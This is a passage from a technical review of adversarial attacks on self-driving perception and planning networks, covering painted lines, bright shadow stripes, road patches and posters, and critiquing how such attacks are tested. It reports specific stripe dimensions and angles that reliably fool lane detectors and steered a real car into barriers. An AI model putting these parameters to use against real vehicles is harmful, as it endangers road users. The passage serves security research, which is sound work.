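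Failure rates in tests of other systems also depend on how the test is set up. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) defines a search-based test by the system, the range of inputs, the fitness function (another name for the objective) and the criterion for failure, and changing any of them can change the failure rate. In *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022), varying only one setting of the fitness function changed the share of runs that revealed a failure in 34 of 39 test problems, by between 2 and 62 percentage points and by 23.6 on average. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), a guided search found twice as many failures as random testing did in the same driving software, Baidu's Apollo, with the same budget.

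A guided search distorts the apparent effect of a parameter too. Suppose that lines in two ranges of angle are equally dangerous, and that a search happens to find the second range first and keeps returning to it. The following figures are invented:

| Rotation | True collision rate | Uniform: runs | Uniform: collisions | Guided: runs | Guided: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 10% | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
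| 30–60° | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| 60–90° | 10% | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 90–120° | 60% | 100 | 60 | 480 | 288 |
| 120–150° | 10% | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 150–180° | 10% | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | | 600 | 160 | 600 | 320 |

The uniform runs produced as many collisions at angles of 30–60 degrees as at 90–120 degrees. In the guided runs, 90% of all collisions occurred at 90–120 degrees, twelve times as many as at 30–60 degrees. Someone who saw only the guided results would conclude that successful patterns have a narrow range of angles.

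Dividing the collisions in each range by the runs in that range recovers the true rates here, but only under the table's assumption that the search spread the lines' positions evenly. Suppose that at 90–120 degrees half the positions always cause a crash and the other half cause one in 20% of runs, so the true rate is 60%. A search that puts 90% of its runs on the positions that always cause a crash will record a rate of 92%.

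Boloor and colleagues report a range of 90 to 115 degrees for the right-hand bend. That range apparently comes from their grid of 375 double lines, so this distortion should not affect it. The distortion would affect any similar range taken from the 600 guided runs.

### Recovering the effects of parameters

One way to correct for uneven sampling is to fit a model to all the runs and average its predictions instead of the raw outcomes. Such a model is a surrogate for the simulator, and the Gaussian process from the search can serve as one. To estimate the effect of an angle a, the analyst draws many random values oᵢ of the other parameters, evenly over their full range, and calculates

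effect(a) = (1/n) · Σ μ(a, oᵢ)

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits the variance of the surrogate's predictions into a part for each parameter and a part for each interaction. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) describes the usual procedure in research on how a learning program's settings affect its performance. The analyst fits a random forest, a set of many decision trees, and splits the variance of its predictions. In the earlier invented table of angles and gaps, the angle accounts for 89% of the variance, the gap for 4% and their interaction for 7%.

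However, a surrogate cannot make up for data that the search never collected. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) examine this problem for Bayesian optimisation in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*. Partial dependence plots average the surrogate's predictions, giving neglected regions the same weight as well-explored ones, so poor predictions in neglected regions can hide or distort an effect that the surrogate has learned well elsewhere. The paper adds confidence bands based on the surrogate's uncertainty and splits the parameter space into regions so that analysts can rely on the better-known ones. *Improving Accuracy of Interpretability Measures in Hyperparameter Optimization via Bayesian Algorithm Execution* (2022) changes the search itself, so that some runs test patterns that would make the estimated effects more accurate.

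*Hyperparameter Importance of Quantum Neural Networks Across Small Datasets* (2022) first tests the surrogate on data held back from the fit and discards it if it predicts badly. This check would suit driving tests. In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), a few outlying combinations with very large errors made each individual parameter look unimportant, and the remedy was to analyse only the better-performing combinations. Using collision momentum as the outcome could cause the same problem, which researchers could avoid by analysing only whether a collision happened.

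Boloor and colleagues' 400 random runs are a reasonable but sparse basis for such an analysis. Spread over four parameters, they are about as dense as a grid with four or five values per parameter. Sampling this sparse might reveal a broad effect of angle but not a peak 25 degrees wide.

Researchers can also start from the worst pattern found and change one parameter at a time. If the car still crashes when the lines move half a metre but not when they turn by 10 degrees, then near that pattern the angle matters more than the position. This gives no information about distant parts of the parameter space, a limitation that *Finding One's Bearings in the Hyperparameter Landscape* (2024) points out for ablation, which changes or removes one element at a time. Removing elements can also mislead when either of two lines is enough to cause a crash. Removing just one then changes nothing, which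 could wrongly suggest that neither matters, so the tests need to include each line alone and the road with neither.

A separate comparison, with random patterns of the same size and colour, tests whether shape matters beyond the amount of paint. If 40 of 100 random patterns push the car as far as the optimised one, its angle and position explain little of the effect. The two-line search kept length and width constant, so its 400 random patterns nearly serve as this control, except that overlaps and any cropping at the canvas edge change the painted area. For an optimised colour image, the equivalent control is a random texture. *Off the Rails* (2026), which attacks recent driving planners, starts its optimisation from random colour values.

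Recent work on explaining driving failures mostly concerns traffic scenarios rather than paint, but it addresses a problem that also arises here, which is how to count near-duplicate failures. Boloor and colleagues count "unique" successful patterns, but two patterns a centimetre apart differ only trivially. *Dynasto* (2026) groups similar failures before counting them, by comparing the positions and speeds of the two vehicles over the last eight steps before a collision. For painted lines, grouping similar drives would show how many distinct weaknesses lie behind, say, 500 crashes.

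The second problem is that neighbouring patterns may cause crashes for different reasons. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from one known failure and varies the conditions around it. It separates variants that cause no failure from those that fail with different symptoms or a different execution trace, and it does not count these different failures as repeats of the original. In a sweep around a harmful line, this would mean counting slow drifts into the opposite lane separately from sudden swerves. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) uses a surrogate model to derive readable rules for when a test fails, with an average accuracy of 83%. Its rules identify failures caused by invalid inputs in control systems and networks, but a rule for adversarial patterns, such as "angle above 90 degrees and gap below 20 pixels", would have the same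 form.

### Gradient search on recorded frames

Bayesian optimisation works poorly with many parameters, and Boloor and colleagues put the usual limit at about 20. *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Boloor and colleagues, 2020) avoids this limit by making the whole calculation from paint to steering differentiable. The method can then calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the steering, and adjust all the parameters at once in the harmful direction. It targets the same imitation network in CARLA.

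The simulator is not differentiable, so they replace most of its work with image compositing. They record a drive on the unmarked road and work out, for each frame, which point on the road every pixel shows. They also fit a formula for how paint colours appear on camera. For one rectangle, the composited pixel is

I = (1 − V) · I⁰ + V · (C·x + b)

where I⁰ is the recorded pixel, V is the fraction of it that the rectangle covers, x is the paint colour, and C and b are the fitted colour correction. The colour has an exact gradient. For the shape, they interpolate between images drawn with slightly smaller and slightly larger values of each parameter.

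Recorded frames do not change with the steering, however, so a pattern that works on them may fail once the car starts to correct itself. Yang and colleagues therefore record two more drives, one with random pushes to the left and one with random pushes to the right. They optimise one pattern for each direction and keep the one with the greater effect. Calibration and recording take 61 simulator runs. The full search takes up to 2.5 hours per scenario, compared with 7 to 25 hours for Bayesian optimisation with 1,000 runs.

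The comparison of the methods used 40 scenarios that the network drove without infractions on the unmarked road. The deviation is the average distance between the paths driven with and without the pattern. The penalty is the sum of points for infractions in traffic, such as 2 for a lane violation and 6 for hitting a vehicle.

| Pattern | Parameters | Deviation: Bayesian / gradient | Penalty: Bayesian / gradient |
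|---|---|---|---|
| One black rectangle | 4 | 0.85 / 0.92 | 3.85 / 4.25 |
| One coloured rectangle | 7 | 0.85 / 0.89 | 4.30 / 5.20 |
| Two | 14 | 0.79 / 1.13 | 4.55 / 5.16 |
| Three | 21 | 0.93 / 1.14 | 4.53 / 6.04 |
| Four | 28 | 0.70 / 1.30 | 3.79 / 6.35 |
| Five | 35 | 0.84 / 1.33 | 4.73 / 6.65 |

The Bayesian column shows how results can reflect the limits of the search. As with free and parallel lines, the worst pattern of five rectangles must be at least as harmful as the worst single rectangle. Yet the deviation under Bayesian optimisation did not grow with the number of rectangles. Someone with only those results might have concluded that the network was no more vulnerable to complex patterns than to simple ones.

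The advantage of gradient search is smaller for simple patterns. Yang and colleagues write that gradient search matched or beat Bayesian optimisation in more than 70% of cases in every setting, but their table gives 53% and 45% for the deviation with one black and one coloured rectangle. The claim fits the table in the first version of the paper, *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020), where the lowest value is 72%. They apparently revised the table without updating the claim.

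The comparison may also be unfair to Bayesian optimisation. Yang and colleagues ran it with their own objective, which sums the steering differences before taking the absolute value, so errors to the left and right cancel. Boloor and colleagues had found that taking the absolute value in every frame worked much better. Gradient search is less affected by this cancelling because it compares the steering with and without paint on the same recorded frame, so later steering corrections don't enter the comparison.

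Much of gradient search's success seems to come from the extra drives. When only the normal drive was recorded, gradient search had lower average penalties than Bayesian optimisation for five of the six pattern types. For five rectangles, its penalty was 4.17 with one drive and 6.65 with three. A pattern optimised on recordings of perfect driving can lose much of its effect when the car begins to move off course.

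These 40 scenarios also provide evidence about the greater danger of right turns, which Boloor and colleagues tested in few places. Under gradient search, the 12 right-turn scenarios had higher average penalties than the 12 left-turn scenarios for every pattern type. But the cars deviated further on left turns for five of the six types. The higher penalties on right turns may therefore be due more to what is beside the car's path than to the paint having a greater effect on the network's steering.

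The evidence on colour is limited. Allowing the colour of a single rectangle to vary raised the penalty from 4.25 to 5.20 but left the deviation about the same. Patterns optimised for a clear noon were less harmful in other conditions. With five rectangles, the penalty fell from 6.65 to 5.87 under cloud, 5.26 in rain and 4.37 at sunset. This suggests that light and contrast matter, although these conditions change the image of the whole road, not just the paint.

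Later researchers found that methods that design patterns outside the simulator have trouble with colour. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, CARLA's daytime lighting bleached the patches, and the experimenters switched off lighting effects on them. Patches designed outside the simulator can look different inside it and fail, so *UNDREAM* (2025) connects differentiable rendering directly to the simulator's graphics.

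Yang and colleagues say very little about the optimised shapes. They show four-rectangle patterns for one straight-road example. The pattern from gradient search made the car veer sharply left in most weather, while the one from Bayesian optimisation had little effect. They give no angles, widths or colours for the patterns from the 40 scenarios. If those patterns shared an angle despite their different random starting points, that would be good evidence that the angle matters. The gradients would also help, since they give the change in steering per degree of rotation or centimetre of width, but the paper does not report them.

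## Lane detectors and tests on real roads

An end-to-end driving model outputs only controls or a path, so researchers have to infer how it interpreted a painted line. A lane detector is a network that marks the lane lines in a camera image, so they can see directly whether it marked the pattern as a line. The patterns that matter should also differ between the two tasks. The imitation network in the painted-line study could use any cue that helped it predict steering, while a lane detector learns from images in which people have labelled the lane lines. Most of those lines are long, narrow, brighter than the asphalt and roughly parallel to the road. Patterns with the same properties should fool the detector, and they generally do.

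Lane detectors are the first stage of automated lane centring, a driver-assistance function that keeps the car in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. Later stages track the lane lines from frame to frame, plan a path between them and steer the car. Researchers often test OpenPilot, an open-source system of this kind from comma.ai.

### Bright stripes within a shadow

The most detailed evidence on geometry comes from *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), whose current version dates from 2026. It concerns "negative shadows", which are bright stripes where sunlight reaches the road through gaps in a shadow. Four numbers describe a stripe: its width, its length, its distance from the nearest lane marking and its angle to that marking. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the better half of its candidates and recombines them, searched for stripes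 that three detectors (CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet) would mark as lane lines. It brightened each stripe in a top-down image of the road, converted the image to the driver's view and calculated

f = ½ · mean(γ₁, γ₂, γ₃) + ½ · mean(δ₁, δ₂, δ₃)

Here γ is the fraction of the stripe that a detector marks as lane line, and δ is 1 if the detector counts the stripe as a line and 0 otherwise. A stripe that completely fools one detector but neither of the others scores one third. The search therefore favours weaknesses that the detectors share and may miss those of a single detector.

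The detectors differed mainly in where a stripe had to lie to fool them. Stripes fooled CLRerNet and TwinLiteNet at a wide range of distances from the real marking, but they fooled HybridNets mostly when they were very close to the centre line or the curb. Stripes consistently fooled all three detectors when they were about 6 to 36 cm wide, more than 10 metres long, near a real marking and angled less than 15 degrees from it.

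The limit on the angle may come partly from the search. The program kept each stripe within one lane, and a stripe of length L at angle β extends L · sin β sideways. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a 10-metre stripe can therefore be angled at most about 21 degrees, and a 30-metre stripe about 7. The search never tried long stripes at steep angles, so its results are not evidence that detectors would ignore them. The follow-up tests seem to conflict with this rule, since they centre on a 30-metre stripe at 8 degrees, which extends 4.2 metres sideways. Either the rule was looser than the paper suggests, or the paper defines the angle slightly differently.

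In those follow-up tests, the researchers varied one parameter at a time, testing each level with the same 100 or so combinations of the other three. They repeated everything at six levels of brightness, which can reveal interactions with contrast. The painted-line sweep could not do this because it kept the colour constant. Stripes 8 and 12 cm wide often failed when they were only slightly brighter than the road, whereas those 15 and 20 cm wide worked better. Stripes 10 and 20 metres long also became less effective at the lowest contrast, while those 30 and 40 metres long mostly did not.

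Angle and distance from the marking made less difference, but the tests covered only 0 to 12 degrees and 1 to 20 cm, a small range in which the search had already succeeded. Outside that range, either one could still determine whether the attack works.

### Contrast and the shadow-removal explanation

The negative-shadow study attributes the false lanes to an "intensity bias" in shadow removal. Lane detection software often tries to remove shadows from the image first so that they don't hide the markings. According to the study, this step preserves a bright area inside a shadow as if it were normally lit road, and the detector then mistakes it for a marking.

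The researchers tested part of this explanation. They started with 2,000 stripes, selected those that had produced a false lane, and reduced the contrast inside each one without changing its shape, its position or the rest of the image. As a control, they made the same adjustment to a similar-sized piece of road elsewhere.

| Detector | False lanes from 2,000 stripes | Removed by lower contrast in the stripe | Removed by the same change elsewhere |
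|---|---|---|---|
| TwinLiteNet | 403 | 99.3% | 18.1% |
| HybridNets | 211 | 99.1% | 4.3% |
| CLRerNet | 263 | 84.4% | 1.5% |

A counterfactual edit like this one changes one thing in an image and keeps the rest fixed, so the result is good evidence that the stripe's contrast caused most of the false lanes. The 18.1% for TwinLiteNet suggests that many of its false lanes were borderline detections, which a change to another piece of road could remove. About 41 of CLRerNet's false lanes remained after the edit, perhaps because the stripe still had enough contrast for the model to detect it as a lane.

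The role of shadow removal remains an inference because, as the researchers accept, the test doesn't isolate a shadow-removal step. Any detector that looks for bright lines will stop marking a line that fades, and it would presumably lose a real marking in the same way.

There is also a simpler account. The study uses a standard model in which the brightness of a point in an image is the light falling on it multiplied by the share of light it reflects:

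I = L · R

A strip of asphalt that receives twice as much light as the road around it looks as bright as a strip of paint that reflects twice as much, so a detector could confuse the two without processing shadows at all. As the paper describes it, the search program brightens the stripe without darkening the road around it. Unless the original images already contained a shadow there, the detectors were reacting to bright stripes on unshaded road. Testing the proposed cause would require running the same detector with and without shadow removal, on stripes of equal contrast inside and outside a shadow.

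As defences, blurring the image and adding noise removed almost none of the false lanes. Both would probably have disrupted a fine pixel pattern, so the detectors seem to respond to the large shape of the stripe. The harshest JPEG compression removed 39 to 45% of the false lanes, but it also visibly degraded the image. Retraining may help a little. *LanEvil* (2024), a benchmark of environmental illusions that mislead lane detectors, reports that training on hard examples improved robustness under illumination effects by 3.76%.

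### Rotation, number and texture

In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) examined the lane detector in a Tesla Model S running 2018 Autopilot software. They extracted the camera image and the detector's output from the car's computer, added small bright marks to the image and recorded whether the detector then found a lane where there had been none. They described the marks with eight parameters: length, width, distance ahead, distance to the side, spacing, added brightness, rotation and number.

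A search program optimised the other parameters, while Jing and colleagues set rotation and number to fixed values and compared all 70 combinations. Their score is

S = (visibility of the false lane) / (visibility of the marks)

The numerator adds up the detector's confidence over the pixels of the false lane, and the denominator adds up the extra brightness over the pixels of the marks. These are the best scores at each rotation, averaged over one to five marks:

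| Rotation | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° | 25° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane line | 466 | 539 | 497 | 469 | 469 | 341 | 268 |
| Right lane line | 293 | 308 | 303 | 289 | 246 | 219 | 177 |

Jing and colleagues conclude that the score falls with rotation and that the number of marks has no significant effect. On the left, however, the score hardly changes up to 20 degrees and then drops sharply. That looks more like a tolerance for roughly lane-like directions than a steady loss of effect. It also fits the 15-degree limit for bright stripes reasonably well, although the systems and measures differ.

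The score divides the strength of the false lane by the visibility of the marks, so it doesn't measure how often the detector fails. A lower score can mean a weaker false lane or more visible marks, and the averages don't distinguish the two. All 70 comparisons also used one camera image. Because the score is divided by visibility, the best marks in five test images were faint, at 7 to 28 grey levels out of 255 above the ground, and much smaller than the negative shadows. The detector had found no lane on the relevant side in those images, so there was no detected line for the marks to override.

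In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) optimised a patch with a grey texture that looks like a dirty road repair. They report a 100% collision rate in their test scenarios, even with automatic emergency braking. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping Assistance System*, an early poster by the group, reports that the patch left the real lane lines uncovered, yet the car running OpenPilot left its lane after 0.9 seconds at 126 km/h, 1.0 second at 105 km/h and 1.3 seconds at 72 km/h. It travelled about 32, 29 and 26 metres in those times, so the distance needed varied much less than the speed.

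The results show that a pattern can mislead a lane detector without looking like a lane line to a person. Resemblance to markings therefore does not fully explain why these patterns work, at least for textures optimised against a particular network. The patch had the same size in all three scenarios, so the results do not show how length, width or angle affects the detector.

### Four detector designs

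*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) compared detectors that find lines in different ways. SCNN, a segmentation network, classifies each pixel as part of a lane line or not. UltraFast picks at most one position per line in each row of the image. PolyLaneNet outputs the coefficients of a curve, and LaneATT starts from straight candidate lines, called anchors, and adjusts them.

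One of the three attacks was a drawn line. The program described it by its width and its start and end points, which determine its angle and length. Because the program optimised the points and width together, the results show how vulnerable each detector was to the most effective line found, but not which angle or width made that line effective.

Sato and Chen first measured accuracy in the usual way, as the share of points on the detected lines that lie within 20 pixels of the true ones. Then they connected each detector to OpenPilot's steering control and simulated 20 recorded highway drives, with an attack to each side. An attack succeeded if, within 2.5 seconds, the car moved more than 0.735 metres sideways from its path without the attack. That is enough for a car in the middle of the lane to touch the line. For each detector, the last column here uses whichever of the four sets of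 lines moved the car most often, including sets optimised on other detectors.

| Detector | Accuracy: no attack / drawn line | Car moved, own lines | Car moved, strongest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% / 78% | 95% | 95% |
| UltraFast | 87% / 58% | 93% | 93% |
| SCNN | 89% / 72% | 70% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% / 68% | 48% | 90% |

LaneATT kept the highest accuracy under attack, but the car left its path most often when using it. PolyLaneNet had the lowest accuracy without an attack and appeared to be the safest in the driving simulation. Part of the reason is that the accuracy measure counts a point as wrong if it is more than 20 pixels from the real line. If a detected line is slightly displaced but parallel to the real one, every point can count as wrong even though the car will still drive straight. A line that fits well for most of its length but bends near the car can do far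 more harm.

Sato and Chen suggest that LaneATT's straight anchors make it sensitive to straight lines on the road. Or, they suggest, it may have adapted too closely to its brighter, higher-contrast training images. They did not test either explanation.

The last column weakens the ranking. Lines optimised on LaneATT moved the car in 90% of scenarios when PolyLaneNet was detecting the lanes, whereas lines optimised on PolyLaneNet did so in 48%. The search on PolyLaneNet therefore greatly underestimated how vulnerable it was. With the strongest set of lines for each detector, the rates range from 83% to 95%. With 40 scenarios each, that spread is too small to support firm conclusions about the four designs.

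### How a car can absorb a false lane

In Sato and Chen's setup, the planner steers for the midpoint between the left and right lane lines. A false line that displaces one of them by a metre therefore moves the target by only half a metre, less than the 0.735 metres that counted as a successful attack. Displacing both lines by a metre in the same direction moves the target by the full metre.

This may help explain a result from the negative-shadow study, which ran OpenPilot in CARLA. A single stripe never caused a traffic violation, even though the detector detected it as a lane marking. The car returned to the original lane geometry or used the curb as its reference. It left its lane only with two parallel stripes, which OpenPilot treated as the two sides of a lane.

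Tracking can absorb errors too. A Kalman filter predicts where a line should be from earlier frames and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new detection:

new estimate = prediction + K · (detection − prediction)

The gain K depends on how uncertain the filter's prediction is compared with the new detection. With a constant K of 0.1, one false detection moves the estimate 10% of the way to the false line. If the false line persists for a second at 20 frames per second, the estimate moves 88% of the way. Tracking is therefore much better at suppressing brief errors than lasting ones. When the researchers added a Kalman filter to the three detectors, it prevented 58.5 to 68.0% of the false lanes that had succeeded in single images.

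The clearest case of a driving system absorbing detection errors involves stop signs. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how often four object detectors missed altered signs, then used those rates in a simulation of a car with tracking, planning and control. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, yet the car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

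The averages did not show where the detectors failed. In one case, the car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph, and the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker had registered the sign by the time the car had to brake. When Wang and colleagues designed attacks that accounted for the braking distance and the rest of the system, violations rose by around 70%. The stages after detection, such as the tracker, had protected the car against attacks that ignored them, but they weren't a dependable defence.

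The simulation may also have overstated how well a tracker absorbs missed detections. It dropped detections randomly at the rate measured for each distance. If a detector misses a sign in 60% of frames independently, the chance of ten misses in a row is only 0.6%. But real misses probably come in runs, because neighbouring frames look alike, and runs are harder for a tracker to bridge.

Lane keeping also differs from stopping at a sign because a car has to recognise a sign only once, in time to brake, but relies on lane lines continuously. A long stripe also stays in view for many frames. So although the zero violations for stop signs are a reason to test whole systems, they are a poor estimate of how often a false lane would change a car's path.

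In the CARLA tests of negative shadows, the average success rate rose with stripe length and reached 93.33% at 35 metres. That equals 14 successes out of 15, and the tests covered 15 combinations of scenario and speed (three scenarios at five speeds), so the figure apparently rests on one outcome per combination. The 95% Wilson interval is 70% to 99%. The paper calls length the dominant factor, but these tests varied only length and speed, so they don't show whether length matters more than width, angle or brightness.

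### Tests with real cameras, cars and observers

For a first physical test, the researchers moved a comma.ai device running OpenPilot along a model road 1.65 metres long. The device mistook brighter stripes for lane boundaries sooner, after 10.2 cm at about 757 lux compared with 63.5 cm at about 40 lux. This result, obtained with a real camera, supports the finding on contrast. But the test was open-loop in that the researchers moved the device by hand, so its steering output did not affect what its camera recorded next.

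In a closed-loop test in a private area, OpenPilot steered a Honda Civic. It took first one stripe and then the other for a lane marking, steered between them and hit cardboard barriers. This shows that the effect can occur in a real car, but it gives no failure rate, because the paper describes a single sequence of events and no comparison drive without stripes. The marked lane was only 1.6 metres wide, narrower than the car and less than half the width of a typical American lane. OpenPilot may rely less on real markings in such an unusual lane.

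Jing and colleagues report that unobtrusive marks misled the Tesla in auto-steer mode. Tencent's Keen Security Lab, where some of them worked, had earlier reported that the car steered only by what its camera recognised as lanes, according to a passage that Sophos quotes. Without a second source of information, the car was less able to correct an error. The lab's earlier test used white dots on a road without lane lines, and lane keeping is not designed for such roads, according to the poster on the dirty road patch. Neither result necessarily holds for Tesla's current software.

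Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran a small hardware study, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, on a robot car with no separate lane detector. The car's network turns the camera image directly into a target point for steering. False lane lines from a projector produced an average steering deviation of 0.27. PGD, which alters the pixels of the digital image, produced 0.42, and overwriting the network's output produced 0.72.

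So bright false lines can affect a network that only steers. The size of the effect here is less clear, because Nguyen and colleagues measured deviation from the average steering of a normal run, and a car on a track with bends deviates from that average even without an attack. Attacks that only delayed or dropped images produced deviations below 0.1, which gives a rough idea of how large this normal deviation is. The car drove at one to two metres per second with no tracking stage, and the study did not vary the geometry of the lines.

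Driver-assistance systems also depend on a person to notice trouble. In the negative-shadow study, 60 people watched simulated drives and pressed a key when something seemed abnormal. The paper's headline figure is that 83.6% of participants failed to notice the stripes. The detailed results instead give the share of trials in which participants missed them, which was 80% on a clear day and 85% on a wet road, an unweighted average of 82.5%.

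On the clear day, viewers raised an alarm in 20% of drives with stripes and 14% of drives without them, so they apparently had little ability to tell the two apart. But the videos showed a car moving at about 8 to 12 km/h on an otherwise empty road, and most of the viewers were in their twenties. The car also stayed on course. A driver who overlooked the stripes might still notice the steering wheel turning if the car veered.

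### Dark lines and bright stripes

Boloor and colleagues don't state which direction counts as zero degrees, so it is uncertain how the angles of their black lines compare with those of the stripes that fool lane detectors. Their most effective lines may have run roughly along the road, like those stripes, or across it, at angles that neither the stripe search nor the Tesla comparison covered.

Lane markings are normally brighter than asphalt, so it is easy to see why a detector trained on them would accept a bright stripe. It is much harder to see why it would accept a black one, which has the opposite contrast. The negative-shadow study predicts that shadow removal would correct dark shapes that resemble lane lines, but it did not test any such shapes.

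The cars also responded differently. OpenPilot steered between two bright stripes, so their position determined where the car went. The black lines mostly made the imitation network steer left, whichever way the road went. The false lanes are therefore weak evidence that the imitation network mistook black lines for a curb. A closer comparison would test both kinds of network on the same stripe, in dark and bright versions with equal contrast to the road.

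## Recorded drives and current detection and planning models

Boloor and colleagues ran their sweep on two networks in two small simulated towns. To compare more models in more places, researchers often use recorded drives. They edit a pattern into camera images from a public dataset such as nuScenes, or from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded scenes. Then they run each model on the same frames with and without the pattern. The models in these studies are much newer than the 2017 imitation network, and the patterns are mostly optimised textures or written signs instead of plain lines.

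### What recorded frames allow and leave out

Every model receives the same traffic, light and camera position, so each scene serves as its own control. If a pattern turns b safe scenes into collisions and c collisions into safe scenes, out of n scenes in total, the collision rate changes by

(b − c) / n

Provided the model always gives the same output for the same input, only the pattern can have caused this change.

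However, these tests are open-loop, so if a model brakes for a pattern, the next frame still comes from a car that did not brake. On a real road, braking would keep the pattern in view longer, and swerving would change its angle in the image. Either could make the error worse or help the model recover.

NAVSIM goes further than comparing outputs by simulating a car that follows the planned path and checking whether the car hits anything, leaves the road or drives the wrong way. *Off the Rails* calls this a closed-loop evaluation, but the planner receives no new image after the car starts to move, so its reaction to the pattern is still open-loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found that a score of this kind agreed well with closed-loop driving, though they tested no adversarial patterns.

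### A random texture as a control

The four planners in *Off the Rails* choose from a set of candidate paths. A network turns the camera images into a bird's-eye map of features, scores each candidate and selects the path with the highest score. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 paths and refines them in two steps. GTRS-DP scores 4,096 paths, GTRS-Aug 8,192 and GTRS-Dense 16,384. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also score each path for predicted safety, such as collision risk.

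Such a planner can respond abruptly to a pattern. Suppose a safe path scores 4.0 and an unsafe one 3.8. A texture that narrows the difference by 0.1 doesn't change the planner's choice, but one that shifts it by 0.3 sends the car down the unsafe path. The average effect of a pattern parameter would describe this response badly.

The researchers pasted a patch onto the image of the nearest vehicle, 5 to 10 metres away, at half the height and half the width of the vehicle's outline. They optimised one patch for each log (a continuous recording) and tested it on the same log, so the results show how well a patch works on scenes it was fitted to. A patch with a random texture served as the control. These are the collision rates:

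| Planner | One log: no patch / random / optimised | All tested logs: no patch / random / optimised |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 16.7% / 25.0% / 33.3% | 1.3% / 2.2% / 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 8.3% / 8.3% / 25.0% | 9.3% / 9.2% / 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 16.7% / 16.7% / 25.0% | 2.6% / 2.6% / 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 8.3% / 8.3% / 33.3% | 0.7% / 0.7% / 2.9% |

According to the paper's text, the random patch left collision rates unchanged on the single log. In its table, this is true for three planners but not for DiffusionDrive, where half of the increase appeared with the random patch. The rates on this log are all multiples of one twelfth, so it probably had 12 scenes. That would mean DiffusionDrive had two collisions without a patch, three with the random patch and four with the adversarial patch. This is very little evidence, because even if patches were as likely to prevent a collision as to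 cause one, two changed scenes would both change in the same direction half the time.

The results over all the tested logs, about half of NAVSIM's test set, are much stronger. DiffusionDrive came too close in time to hitting something (unsafe time-to-collision) in 4.9% of scenes without a patch, 7.1% with the random patch and 22.8% with the optimised one. GTRS-Dense's rate changed little, from 0.8% to 2.6%, although it had the largest increase in collisions on the single log. GTRS-Dense isn't robust in general, though, because faint changes to all the pixels of the front camera image raised its collision rate from 7.9% to 25.8%.

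The study also reports an attack success rate, which is harder to interpret because it counts any drop in the driving score as a success. By that measure, the random patch succeeded on 42 to 55% of logs, about what would be expected if it shifted scores slightly up or down at random.

The control makes it unlikely that the mere presence of a patch on a vehicle caused most of the extra collisions, but it doesn't identify which feature of the optimised texture did. The texture may differ from a random one in its colours, contrast, large shapes or resemblance to something the planner has learned to recognise. The control may also have been weak. If it consisted of random pixels, like the starting point of the optimisation, shrinking the patch and then the camera image would have averaged much of it to grey. A stronger control would be the optimised patch cut into tiles and shuffled, which would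 keep its colours but destroy its large shapes.

The type of failure depended partly on what the search rewarded. In the tests with faint pixel changes, removing the reward for sideways movement cut DiffusionDrive's off-road rate from 40.5% to 3.8%. The patches, which the paper describes as collision-focused, mainly caused frontal collisions and hardly changed the off-road rates. Like the failures found with any optimised pattern, these are a biased sample of what could go wrong. They also differ from the failures with painted lines, which mostly drew the car out of its lane.

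### Vivid and road-like posters

A pattern on the road can also make a car react to an obstacle that isn't there. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested flat posters on 3D object detectors, which estimate the positions and sizes of road users from camera images. The posters measured 2 × 4 metres and lay 7 to 10 metres from the car. An attack succeeded if the detector reported an object within a set distance of the poster's centre. They ran six detectors on 1,000 nuScenes frames, with two poster locations in each frame.

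An earlier method had optimised the poster's pixels directly, which produced vivid, abstract patterns. Wang and colleagues instead trained a generator to fool the detector while keeping the poster similar to more than 2,000 drone photographs of road surfaces. These are the success rates averaged over the six detectors:

| Poster | Within 2.0 m | Within 1.5 m | Within 1.0 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
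| None | 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 0% |
| Random | 3% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Photograph of a vehicle | 25% | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| Road-like | 49% | 42% | 32% | 17% |
| Generated without the road-like requirement | 80% | 71% | 55% | 29% |
| Vivid | 88% | 80% | 63% | 34% |

At every distance, the vivid poster was about twice as successful as the road-like ones at producing false objects. When the road-like posters did produce false objects, the detectors placed them nearly as close to the poster's centre. The comparison favours the road-like posters, because Wang and colleagues adapted each one to its scene but used a single vivid poster for all scenes. Without that adaptation, the success rate of road-like posters on one detector fell from 62.6% to 23.4%, compared with 91.0% for the vivid poster.

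Dropping the road-like requirement raised the average from 49% to 80%. Because the requirement restricts colour, contrast and shape together, the result does not show which of them the detectors respond to.

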